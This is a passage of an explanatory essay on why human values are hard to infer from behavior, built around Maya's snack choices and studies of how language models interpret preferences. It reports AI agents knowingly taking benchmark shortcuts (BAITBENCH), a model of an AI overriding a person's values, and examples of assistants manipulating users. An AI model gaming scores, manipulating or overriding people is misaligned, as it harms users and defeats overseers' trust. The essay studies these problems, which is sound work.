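The response-time prediction is the closest, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 200 people, and the standard error of the 33.5% figure is about 3.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst predictions. When Benkert and colleagues repeatedly resampled the two groups that saw defaults, the response-time prediction was the most accurate in 57% of samples, but they kept the 33.5% benchmark fixed, so the 57% leaves out the benchmark's own sampling error.

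Even a perfect estimate would only show what people choose when nothing favors either option. The caterer still wouldn't know whether Maya values sparing herself the walk.

### When a slow choice isn't a close one

People can also be quick or slow for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Benkert and colleagues cite a classic example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Anyone offered a trip to Paris or the same trip plus a dollar will immediately choose the trip with the dollar, though the extra dollar hardly matters, while someone choosing between Paris and Rome may take a long time to decide even if the choice matters a great deal to them.

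Preferences may also change as a person thinks. In *Please Take a Minute*, Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023) studied decisions that affect other people and found that participants cared more about the total benefit to everyone as they deliberated over a minute. They question whether economists should base welfare judgments on quick choices of this kind. A user who taps a gossip clip in half a second may strongly prefer gossip or may not have thought about it yet. Response time doesn't show whether the user's first reaction or their considered one is closer to what they value.

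These complications matter for AI developers, who could easily record how long people take to compare two answers. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) applies a similar method to surveys, using response times to rank how strongly different groups prefer something and to indicate when a standard analysis may be inadequate. With AI answers, though, much of the delay may be reading time, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say researchers would need to separate from the time spent deciding. Xing's evaluators struggle to notice subtle factual errors, which presents a harder problem. If someone takes two minutes to find a dangerous mistake in a medical answer, a learner that treats slowness as near-indifference would infer that the mistake hardly mattered.

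### Reading Alice's code

A learner that could see how a person reaches a decision wouldn't have to infer this from how quickly they decide. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat her, but his confident play suggests he has it.

They imagine that Alice is a computer program and write two versions of it:

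| | For money | For love |
|---|---|---|
| What the program uses to estimate Alice's chance of winning | Her cards and the cards on the table | Bob's behavior |
| When it calls | The chance is above one half | The chance is below one half |

Both programs call in this hand, but someone reading their code would say that the first wants to win and the second wants to lose.

This reading assumes that the variable names are accurate. The programs would run identically if every variable had a meaningless name, so the label "chance of winning" is only a hint from the programmer. If the number in the second program were actually Alice's chance of losing, that program would call when she was likely to win, and she would be playing for money.

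An investigator can test this by dealing Alice different hands, having Bob act differently, and checking whether the number rises when she is more likely to win. They can also see immediately from the code which evidence she relies on, while someone watching her play might need many hands to work this out.

But the code doesn't rule out the twin. Suppose the investigator has confirmed that the second program calls when it estimates that Alice will probably lose. Alice may want to lose, or she may want to win but have a bug that reverses the final comparison, and the code would be the same either way. Most readers will choose the first explanation because they assume that the last step of a decision serves the agent's goal. Nothing in the program states that assumption, though it is a sensible one, much like Lewis's requirement that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what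 he does.

### What a perfect brain model would leave out

Brains don't have variable names, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that anyone trying to read a person's preferences from their brain would first have to work out what its "symbols" are and what they stand for.

Suppose scientists had a perfect simulation of Maya's brain. They could run it in every kitchen to produce her complete policy and measure her response times. They could also switch off her craving for cake and see what she chooses, which no observer of her behavior can do. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Steven Byrnes asked whether even this would help without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The simulation predicts what each brain state leads to, but it doesn't identify which states are preferences.

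Humans judge each other's preferences fairly well, so some part of the brain must do this, and an AI could try to find that part and copy it. Armstrong thinks this might work, but in his pessimistic scenario that part is so entangled with the rest of the brain that finding it raises the same problem again.

Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists distinguish *wanting*, the motivation to get something, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, no longer sought food. Yet when researchers put sugar in their mouths, they still made the same facial movements as healthy rats. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat more without any sign that they enjoyed the food more.

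If similar systems drive Maya's choices, she may want cake every afternoon and barely enjoy it. A function that defined her values as what she likes could then recommend fruit, while one that defined them as what she wants would recommend cake. Her remark that she wishes she ate less suggests a third definition, what she endorses on reflection. Someone who sits with a dying parent may enjoy none of it and still think it the most worthwhile thing they did that year, so people don't value only what they like.

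Here is how a perfect brain model could help with some of the ambiguities from earlier sections, and what it would still need:

| Two accounts of Maya | What the model could show | What someone must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| She loves cake, or she eats it to attract colleagues | Whether she still takes cake when she no longer expects company | Which brain activity represents expecting company |
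| Distance triggers a lazy habit, or she values convenience | Whether distance affects how she evaluates the snacks or only how she moves | Which stages of a decision express values |
| She gives in to temptation when alone, or hides her tastes in company | How much she enjoys the cake, and how much she fears being judged | Whether enjoyment outweighs her disapproval |
| She pursues what she prefers, or always the opposite | Whether getting what she pursues gives her pleasure | That pleasure generally counts in favor of something |

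Some of these assumptions are more doubtful than others. Scientists can test which brain activity represents company by changing what Maya expects and observing how her brain responds. Few people would deny that pleasure generally counts in something's favor, so brain data could give strong grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that Maya always pursues the opposite of what she prefers. But thoughtful people disagree about whether her enjoyment of cake outweighs her disapproval of it. Scanning their brains too would explain why they disagree, but it wouldn't show who is right.

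## Have language models already learned the missing assumptions?

People may disagree about whether Maya's enjoyment of cake outweighs her disapproval of it, but they agree that many other choices are mistakes, and they have written much of this down. Advice columnists tell readers they are staying in a job out of fear. Psychology textbooks explain why hearing a random number shouldn't change what someone pays for chocolate. A language model learns by predicting text like this, and to predict it well, the model has to pick up something about what people want and when they make mistakes.

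Language models may have already learned the missing assumptions, and this is probably the strongest reason to doubt that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem sets a practical limit. They argued that a sensible account of a person is long because it has to include a list of errors. If a language model has already learned most of that list, developers don't have to write it. They can describe Maya's behavior to the model and ask it what she wants.

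Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* how language models changed what safety researchers worry about. Dragan used to worry about a robot told to clean a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. In 2015, it wasn't clear how the robot could learn that people would want to keep the house of cards. Some researchers tried to infer this from the fact that it was there at all. By 2024, anyone could ask Gemini, Google's language model, and it would answer that someone probably cared about the house of cards.

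None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers what people write as well as what they do. A model can learn that most people would say Maya gave in to temptation, but this doesn't establish that they would be right. A developer supplies the missing premise by deciding to treat such judgments as roughly correct. That is a normative assumption, but it is far shorter than the catalogue it replaces and probably more accurate than anything a programmer could write by hand. Its main drawback is that the model also learns the errors people share.

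### Turning reasons into preference dimensions

Common sense can help a learner even when the person makes no mistakes, because the options in most choices differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes and probably didn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard statistical model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

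Their method has a language model supply the plausible reasons:

1. The researchers select pairs of options, such as movies, some similar and some very different.
2. The model lists reasons to choose each option.
3. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. One dimension for movies is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as a low example and *The Color Purple* as a high one.
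4. The model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and the researchers convert these judgments into scores.
5. A second model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*. For each dimension, the researchers find the combination of these numbers that best reproduces the scores.

With ten dimensions, ten weights describe a person's preferences. If option x is higher than option y by u₁ on the first dimension, u₂ on the second and so on, then

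P(x over y) = σ(θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀)

where θ₁ to θ₁₀ are the weights and σ is the logistic function from Maya's snack choices.

Suppose a learner has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers and observes 20 choices. The choices supply at most 20 independent comparisons, so the weights could change in at least 4,076 independent ways without affecting the probability of any choice. With only ten weights, 20 varied choices can be enough to determine them all approximately. Any ten dimensions would have this advantage, so it matters whether the language model's ten are good ones.

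### What the two experiments found

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments after publicly recording their hypotheses. In one, 450 people read about everyday moral dilemmas and chose the action that was "more ethical or understandable." In the other, 449 people chose which of two movies they would rather watch right now. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model fitted to the other choices predicted each one.

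Some participants also gave feedback. After each choice, they saw three inferences that the model had drawn from it, such as that they like highly emotional movies. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love." The table shows the change in accuracy on the held-out choices, in percentage points:

| | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
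|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Rating inferences on five levels, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gains in the first row are large for so few choices, but they are measured against random dimensions, which are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried a purely statistical method that picks the ten dimensions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted somewhat better than this method on the dilemmas and about equally well on the movies. For movies, then, the main advantage of the language model's dimensions is that people can read and correct them. The corrections helped most when only a few choices were available and made little difference when there were more.

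Here too, better predictions don't show that the inferred values are right. If a participant picks a light comedy every time but wishes they watched more documentaries, a model that weights humor heavily will predict the next choice correctly, and the prediction will count as a success in this experiment. Because the formula assumes noisy rationality, the method cannot represent the comedies as a lapse. The language model provides an assumption about which features people tend to care about, but not about when they err.

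For movies, people who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, even though their edits didn't improve predictions of their choices. They may have recognized something about their values that their choices didn't reflect, or they may simply have liked seeing their own answers repeated back to them. Testing how well the summaries predict further choices can't show which explanation is right.

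*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model's common sense in a similar way for robots. Someone guides a robot arm holding a coffee mug along a curved path and says "stay away," without saying from what. The language model compares this path with the shortest one, infers that the person probably meant the laptop, and lists which facts about the scene matter. The learner then penalizes reward functions that depend on anything else. This method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. Like the method for movies, it still assumes the person is noisily rational.

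### Can models tell mistakes from preferences?

A language model might do better if it interpreted behavior directly, without a formula that assumes noisy rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models available in 2024 interpret other people's choices. For example, someone who takes one candy when they could have had two others instead probably likes that candy a lot. The models ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. When the models reasoned step by step, the correlation between their rankings and people's was 0.66 for the smallest model and 0.97 for GPT-4o.

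By this measure, the more capable models interpret people much as people interpret each other. But people wrongly interpret each other as almost perfectly rational. In another experiment, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would take. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to people's actual choices than when they asked about people.

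Suppose Maya buys a lottery ticket every week because she greatly overestimates her chance of winning. An interpreter who assumes that she understands the odds will conclude that she enjoys the thrill, and an assistant that acts on that conclusion will keep buying her tickets. A language model's training data presumably includes writing about how people misjudge small probabilities. In these tests, though, the models mostly relied on the everyday assumption that people know what they are doing, and the more capable models relied on it more.

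Newer evidence is less direct because it concerns models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains by default. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answer preference questions more like people do, but often answer belief questions rationally. A model with either tendency could still recognize people's errors.

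*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested a related ability to tell a person's values from superficial tastes. In its introductory example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of those doctors practice family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or that they want family doctors. The researchers showed nine models up to 40 choices in which a value and a superficial feature always went together, then had the models predict choices in which the two were separated. Only 30% of the predictions favored the value.

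The models did no better with 40 examples than with five, as the theory predicts, because both explanations fit every example equally well and the models had to rely on their prior assumptions. Larger models followed the value slightly less often than smaller ones, and explicitly telling models to follow it raised the average only to 33%. The low score isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may really like it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the right prediction. But it does show that these models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1, didn't make the researchers' intended assumption by default.

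A more recent model also has trouble naming preferences from demonstrations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of preferences for particular options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the washing when it made its own plan for the task.

None of these tests shows whether a model can tell mistakes from preferences. A direct test would need people whose errors the experimenters could verify independently, such as bettors who wrongly think a fair coin is due to land on tails. The existing results show that as models become more capable, their interpretations get closer to people's, which is an improvement only where people's interpretations are right.

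### Answers that change with the wording

If a model has learned what people want, developers could simply ask it. Dragan considered this promising in 2024 but noted that a model's answer can depend on whether it has to explain it. One model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too costly. When it had to explain its answer, it answered no because the happiness would be fake, but when it only had to answer yes or no, it answered yes. Developers who want to use the model's judgment have to know which answer to use.

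Newer models seem to give consistent moral verdicts under simple rewording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning, but ten pairs are too few to estimate consistency precisely.

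Other changes have larger effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models saw the identical text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a reader might discount a narrator's account of their own quarrel. But many verdicts also changed when only the instructions differed, for example when the models had to explain before judging instead of after.

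In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models with a change in wording that should not affect their judgments. They showed the models a dilemma with a proposal that someone "should" or "should not" do something, and asked whether they agreed. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The American commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it, but 98% of the time they disagreed with the proposal that he should not. These figures overstate how much the models' judgments changed, because the models had to agree or disagree and couldn't express doubt, and human coders found that many apparent endorsements weren't real. Still, every model's answers shifted more than chance would explain.

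In this test, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to framing as the version that doesn't. Larger models were somewhat more stable, but the relationship was weak, and the smallest models also ran under different conditions. All the models in these three studies are older than the best ones now available, so current models may well be more consistent.

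Even a perfectly consistent model could be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments it had scored itself. After the training, reversing the order of the options in highly ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But the model became more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem, and it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. Consistency also can't rule out the twin with opposite values, who is exactly as consistent as the original.

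### From knowing to aiming

Dragan's other concern was that a model could know what people want without aiming at it, because developers usually train it to score highly on a reward model fitted to human feedback. Suppose the feedback rewards a coding model whenever its changes to a program go live. The reward model may then learn that more live changes are better, even when they contain flaws that reviewers missed. The coding model could know that nobody wants those flaws, but as Dragan put it, "that's not the optimization target we give it."

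One solution is to build the reward model from the language model's own judgments. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this without human labels. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels on statements such as "answer A is more helpful than answer B." It then adds and revises labels to maximize

U = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

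where α sets the balance between the two. A contradiction would be labeling A better than B and also B better than A.

When one answer in each comparison must be better, reversing every label creates no contradictions, so the second term can't distinguish the right labels from their opposites. If the algorithm settles on the right ones, this is presumably because the language model has learned how people use the word "helpful," which makes the correct labels easier to predict from each other. In that case, the assumption that rules out the reversed labels comes from human usage.

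The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they are better evidence that the two methods agree than that either captures what people value. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the algorithm to moral judgments. Using it, all four models tested matched people's verdicts on everyday behavior at least 81% of the time. On a second set of moral questions, a model with 70 billion parameters did about 12 percentage points better than one with 8 billion.

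Developers can therefore turn some of a model's knowledge into a training target, which answers part of Dragan's concern. But this doesn't ensure that the trained model will act on what it knows. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut to a high score. The agents didn't take the shortcut in 42.9% of runs. When they took it, an AI judge found that six of the seven models showed awareness of what they were doing in at least 88% of those runs and submitted the result anyway.

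A model can be aware that it is taking a shortcut without knowing that people would object to it. In the runs where it took a shortcut, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid about 35% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so about 1% of the time. The runs where a model raised this doubt and submitted the result anyway are the clearest examples of the gap between knowing what people want and aiming to do it.

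### Where shared judgments run out

A model can't learn from text what nobody has written. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked a language model only which of two poems was better, their algorithm did no better than guessing. General knowledge about people can suggest what Maya probably likes, but if her tastes are unusual, the model needs information from her.

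More information about Maya won't help when people disagree about how to interpret it. Madur's five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for disagreement. But most of them are also cases that moral philosophers already dispute. With reasoning, an average of 6.7 out of 10 pairs of models agreed, up from 5.4, though the sample is too small to show that the effect is real. Even full agreement might only reflect that the models learned from similar texts.

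The same problem arises with Maya's pull toward the nearest plate. Some writers praise people who accept small comforts, and others urge them to overcome their laziness. A good enough model might predict that 60% of people would call her choice a mistake and 40% would say that she values convenience. That prediction would only describe people's opinions, so a developer who concludes from it that her choice is a mistake has to assume that the majority is right about her. Someone else could reasonably give more weight to people who know her, or to Maya herself.

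## What does greater capability change, and what does it leave unchanged?

A more capable AI would know far more about Maya when deciding whether her tendency to choose the nearest plate is a mistake. It could predict her choices after watching her for a few days and work out how an afternoon slice of cake affects her sleep and teeth. If she avoids fruit because she wrongly thinks it makes her hungry, the AI could find that out and tell her. It would also think of experiments that a human observer might miss.

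Some of those experiments would resolve ambiguities. An AI that thought of swapping the plates would find out within a few weeks whether Maya loves cake or just takes whatever is nearest, while someone who only recorded her choices in the original kitchen could watch for decades without learning this.

### Odds that don't move

Suppose the swap shows that she likes fruit more by 0.65 but feels a pull of 1.5 toward whatever is nearest. Neither the swap nor any other kitchen experiment would show whether the pull is a value or a lazy habit. If it is a value, she is 0.85 better off with cake when the cake is nearer (1.5 − 0.65). If it is a habit, she is 0.65 better off with fruit.

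Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.8 to her wanting the cake and 0.2 to her preferring fruit, so the odds are 4 to 1. Both accounts predict the same behavior, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million days of watching her.

The odds can still move early on. Florens and Simoni (2021) point out in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that data can be informative about something it doesn't identify if the learner already believes that thing is related to something the data does identify. Suppose the AI starts with even odds, but believes that 40% of people who value convenience have a pull as strong as Maya's, compared with 10% of people who are merely lazy. Measuring her pull then moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favor of her valuing convenience. Once the AI knows how strong the pull is, more days of observation don't change the odds. The 40% and 10% are starting beliefs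 that the AI can't confirm by observing her kitchen.

A more capable AI can also consider more explanations, which may leave it less certain. A simple program that considers only noisy rationality will conclude that Maya wants cake. A better one will also consider the pull, and an even better one may consider that she finds taste and health incomparable. Losing false confidence is an improvement, though people might expect a smarter observer to converge steadily on one answer.

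An AI also doesn't gain evidence by analyzing the same records further. Alpay and Alpay propose tracing every statement in a personal archive to its original source, and note that copying a claim through five summaries doesn't create five sources. They also argue that an AI can revise its conclusions until they stop changing and still not have found the right action.

### What the remaining doubt costs

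Suppose an AI stocks the kitchen and can put out only one snack, in its usual place. The table shows what each policy is worth per meal, counting fruit as zero:

| What the AI serves | If she wants cake (probability 0.8) | If she prefers fruit (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cake | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Always fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever is better for her | 0.85 | 0 | 0.68 |

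At these odds, the AI should serve cake. It can't achieve the result in the last row without knowing her values, so the ambiguity causes a loss of 0.68 − 0.55 = 0.13 per meal.

An AI that controls 10,000 meals loses 1,300 of the benefit it could have achieved. That is 19%, the same share as for an AI that controls one meal, because the expected benefit grows in the same proportion, from 0.55 to 5,500. If only averages matter, scale alone is no reason to refuse the more powerful AI.

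The averages don't show how the risk depends on whether the meals go to one person or many. If all 10,000 meals are Maya's, the AI has an 80% chance of gaining 8,500 and a 20% chance of losing 6,500. If the meals go to 10,000 people whose values vary independently in the same proportions, about 2,000 of them get the wrong snack and the total is almost certain to be close to 5,500. However, spreading the meals across many people doesn't reduce the risk if the AI's doubt is about the premise that a pull of this kind counts as a value, because a wrong premise would be wrong for all 10,000 people.

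Resolving the question also becomes more worthwhile as reach increases. An investigation that resolved it at a loss of 50 units would not be justified for one meal, but its benefits would exceed that loss after about 385 meals. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a more general result in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Under broad conditions, an agent that is uncertain about its own values benefits on average from pausing to refine them. This is a reason to investigate before acting at scale, but it doesn't establish which of two refinements is right.

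The proportion lost to ambiguity does change when a more capable AI takes on new kinds of decisions. An assistant that only chooses between fresh and stale cake loses nothing, since fresh cake is better on either account of Maya. Once it chooses between cake and fruit, it loses 19%. If it could redesign the office so that nobody had to get up, doing so would greatly help Maya on one account and entrench her worst habit on the other. Christiano similarly contrasts giving driving directions with designing a city.

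### Imitating people and improving on them

Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and perform as well as experts. He is more concerned that developers would still need a model of human error. Developers usually judge a model of a person by its accuracy, but the most accurate possible model of Maya does exactly what Maya does, mistakes included. To choose better than she does, an AI has to discard part of her behavior. Discarding any part makes the model less accurate, so accuracy can't be used to decide which part to discard. That decision requires a theory of her mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair."

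If Maya prefers cake, an AI that copies her by serving cake on 70% of days achieves an average value of 0.39 per meal. An AI that treats her fruit days as slips and always serves cake achieves 0.55. But if she actually prefers fruit, always serving cake is worse for her than copying her, with a value of −0.65 per meal instead of −0.46.

Chess seems to provide a counterexample, because a model that learns only by imitating people can beat everyone it imitated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online games. Two models, one trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached ratings of about 1500.

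Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation could not have done this. Suppose three players find the best move in some position 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A model that reproduces their moves in the same proportions finds it 60% of the time, the players' average, so it can't beat the best of them. The models improved because the researchers had them nearly always play the move to which they assigned the highest probability. In this position, that finds the best move nearly every time.

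Playing the most likely move helps when mistakes vary but good moves recur. But a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than they did, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of diversity in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea under ideal conditions in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about an invented world and made random errors about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

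People's errors about values may not scatter like this. If most people take the nearest snack out of laziness, the most common choice is the mistake. Abreu and colleagues accept that nonexperts often share misconceptions, but suggest that a model can still do well if people who know a subject write about it more than others do. They also consider how a model could combine facts that no single expert has. An AI might answer many factual questions about Maya by combining a psychologist's findings about habits with what Maya's sister knows about her. But chess games have winners, and Abreu and colleagues could check every answer about the world they invented, whereas we have no such way to check whether Maya's convenience counts.

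An AI could instead try to imitate a better-informed Maya, by predicting what she would choose if she had all the facts and a month to reflect. This seems the most promising kind of imitation, but it still assumes that reflection would bring her closer to what she values, when it might change what she values.

A superhuman science of the brain wouldn't automatically provide the theory of mistakes either. Christiano thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing, it is most likely something like reproductive success. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same problem for explanations of biases as an efficient use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. These explanations may be correct, but inferring people's values from them requires assuming that people value what evolution selected for. An AI that made this assumption might understand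 Maya's appetite perfectly and still advise her to have more children, even if she didn't want them.

### When an AI can change what people want

So far, the AI has only chosen what to give Maya. A sufficiently capable AI could also change what she chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann explain in an appendix why it might. Their mildest example is a system that shows people manipulative ads and then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. Their most extreme examples are drugs and coercive brain surgery.

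In their model, the AI makes a single choice. It can leave a person alone, or it can *override* them by picking a new reward function and turning them into someone who pursues it with perfect rationality. The AI considers two accounts of what the person values. On the likely account, their values are the same whatever the AI does. On the unlikely account, which has a small probability ε, overriding them really does change what is good for them, so that they now value whatever the AI made them pursue. The expected value of overriding is then

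ε × (total value by the new reward function) + (1 − ε) × (total value by the old one)

The AI picks the new reward function, so it can look for one that is easy to satisfy. Suppose it could make Maya crave plain crackers, which she can eat all day. By her likely values, the coming year is worth 10 to her if the AI leaves her alone and 9 if she spends it on crackers. By the new reward function, a year of crackers is worth 200. With ε = 0.01, the AI compares

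- overriding her: 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91
- leaving her alone: 10

It therefore overrides her, although it is 99% sure that this makes her worse off. It would do so for any chance of helping her above about 0.5%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny chance of getting it. Watching Maya afterwards wouldn't correct the AI, because she would pursue crackers enthusiastically whichever account of her values were true.

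The calculation depends on an exchange rate between the two reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann set one by limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 per step, so a total of 200 takes at least 200 steps. Their exchange rate is a convention, and a different one can reverse the result. Suppose that, for each reward function, the AI instead measures outcomes as a share of the best possible total. Overriding Maya then scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.90, while leaving her alone scores 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The calculation about meals also needs an exchange rate, but there the two reward functions differ much less in scale. A more capable AI can calculate faster with either exchange rate, but its observations of Maya don't determine which one to use.

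Changing the scale doesn't protect someone who is irrational. Suppose Maya, left alone, achieves only 7 out of a possible 10 by her own values. An AI that could make her perfectly rational would raise this to 10, so it would override her even if it were certain of her values. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences shouldn't blindly obey that person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the robot that served those preferences best would take control away from the person.

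They acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination and mental integrity. They define an override as any action that puts a person in a situation where their behavior falls far short of their values. By that definition, failing to make Maya perfectly rational is also an override, which is not what most people mean by the word.

The result applies to an AI that maximizes expected reward and takes a 1% account at face value. It doesn't predict that real AI systems will do this. But only a very capable AI can override anyone, and having that option makes small doubts about values matter much more than they did when the AI was choosing snacks. To rule out overriding Maya, we have to add a premise about how much her control over her own choices is worth.

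### Could a capable AI choose the premises well?

People choose such premises all the time, and an AI that is better than people at most other things might be better at this too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that behavior can't supply the premises.

Some disagreements about premises may be partly about facts. A capable AI might discover that pulls like Maya's disappear as soon as people notice them, or that they come from the same process as habits that nearly everyone disowns. Either discovery could change the minds of people who think she values convenience, though it wouldn't prove that her pull is a mistake.

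The rest of the work is philosophical. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, defines human-like philosophy as the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and argues that AIs will need it to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. One example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this case, but people may still want an AI to do it their way. Teaching an AI ethics might then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

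Carlsmith separates being capable of such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects the capability to come by default, eventually, because an AI that is better than humans across the board will also be better at working out how humans would extend their ethics. Disposition is the bigger concern, as it was for Dragan, who worried that models would know what people want without aiming at it. If the human way of doing ethics is only one of many, an AI won't necessarily pick it up by becoming good at other subjects. Ethics also lacks the empirical feedback that forecasters eventually get when they learn whether a prediction came true. Moral philosophers learn only whether other people came to agree with them.

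Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An advanced AI will often be able to predict how someone will respond to anything it might say, so it will constantly have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. It can't always ask the person, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. The person's answer may also depend on how the AI words the question, in which case the AI influences the answer by choosing the wording.

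In a related example from Spizzirri, an assistant learns that trusting users are easier to help, so it builds rapport, and its users then approve things they would otherwise have refused. Explicit approval seemed to be enough when the developers wrote the rule about getting consent, but now people can approve something without choosing it freely. Spizzirri concludes that any fixed statement of values will fit worse as AI becomes more capable and changes the world around it. This supports the worry that ambiguity grows with capability, but it is also a reason to want AIs that can revise their premises sensibly, which is what optimists hope for.

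Carlsmith doesn't think everything depends on getting philosophy right. We can see without subtle analysis that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and people survive many philosophical errors. He suggests first building AIs that are safe in these obvious ways, then using them to help with the harder questions. But questions about manipulation are hard to postpone, because these first AIs would already be able to manipulate the researchers working with them.

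The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs able to answer the major moral questions correctly are possible in principle. Even if AIs don't reach those answers, the writer thinks they will probably get closer than humans. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they can do some philosophy, and developers could aim for that ability directly. If moral truths depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI might find them more easily because it could predict those values.

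The essay describes two ways to do this. In the first, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce. In the second, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on questions whose answers can't be checked.

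Shulman's plan would rule out many bad ways of reasoning, but it could still leave AIs with different assumptions about what people value. Two AIs could do equally well in physics and forecasting, yet one could treat what a person endorses on reflection as decisive while the other gives priority to what they enjoy. Checkable questions would reveal this difference only if it also affected the AIs' physics or forecasts. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that better reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent, leaving wrong starting points in place. The essay suggests trusting conclusions on which different AIs converge. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached those conclusions independently, but much weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same books.

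A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people disagree so much about philosophy that a lot of it must be wrong, which is a problem for both kinds of optimist. Developers then seem to have to either impose one tradition on everyone or build AIs that reproduce the whole range of disagreement, and the commenter found neither acceptable. The commenter also doubted that human graders could be trusted once a superhuman AI was optimizing for their approval.

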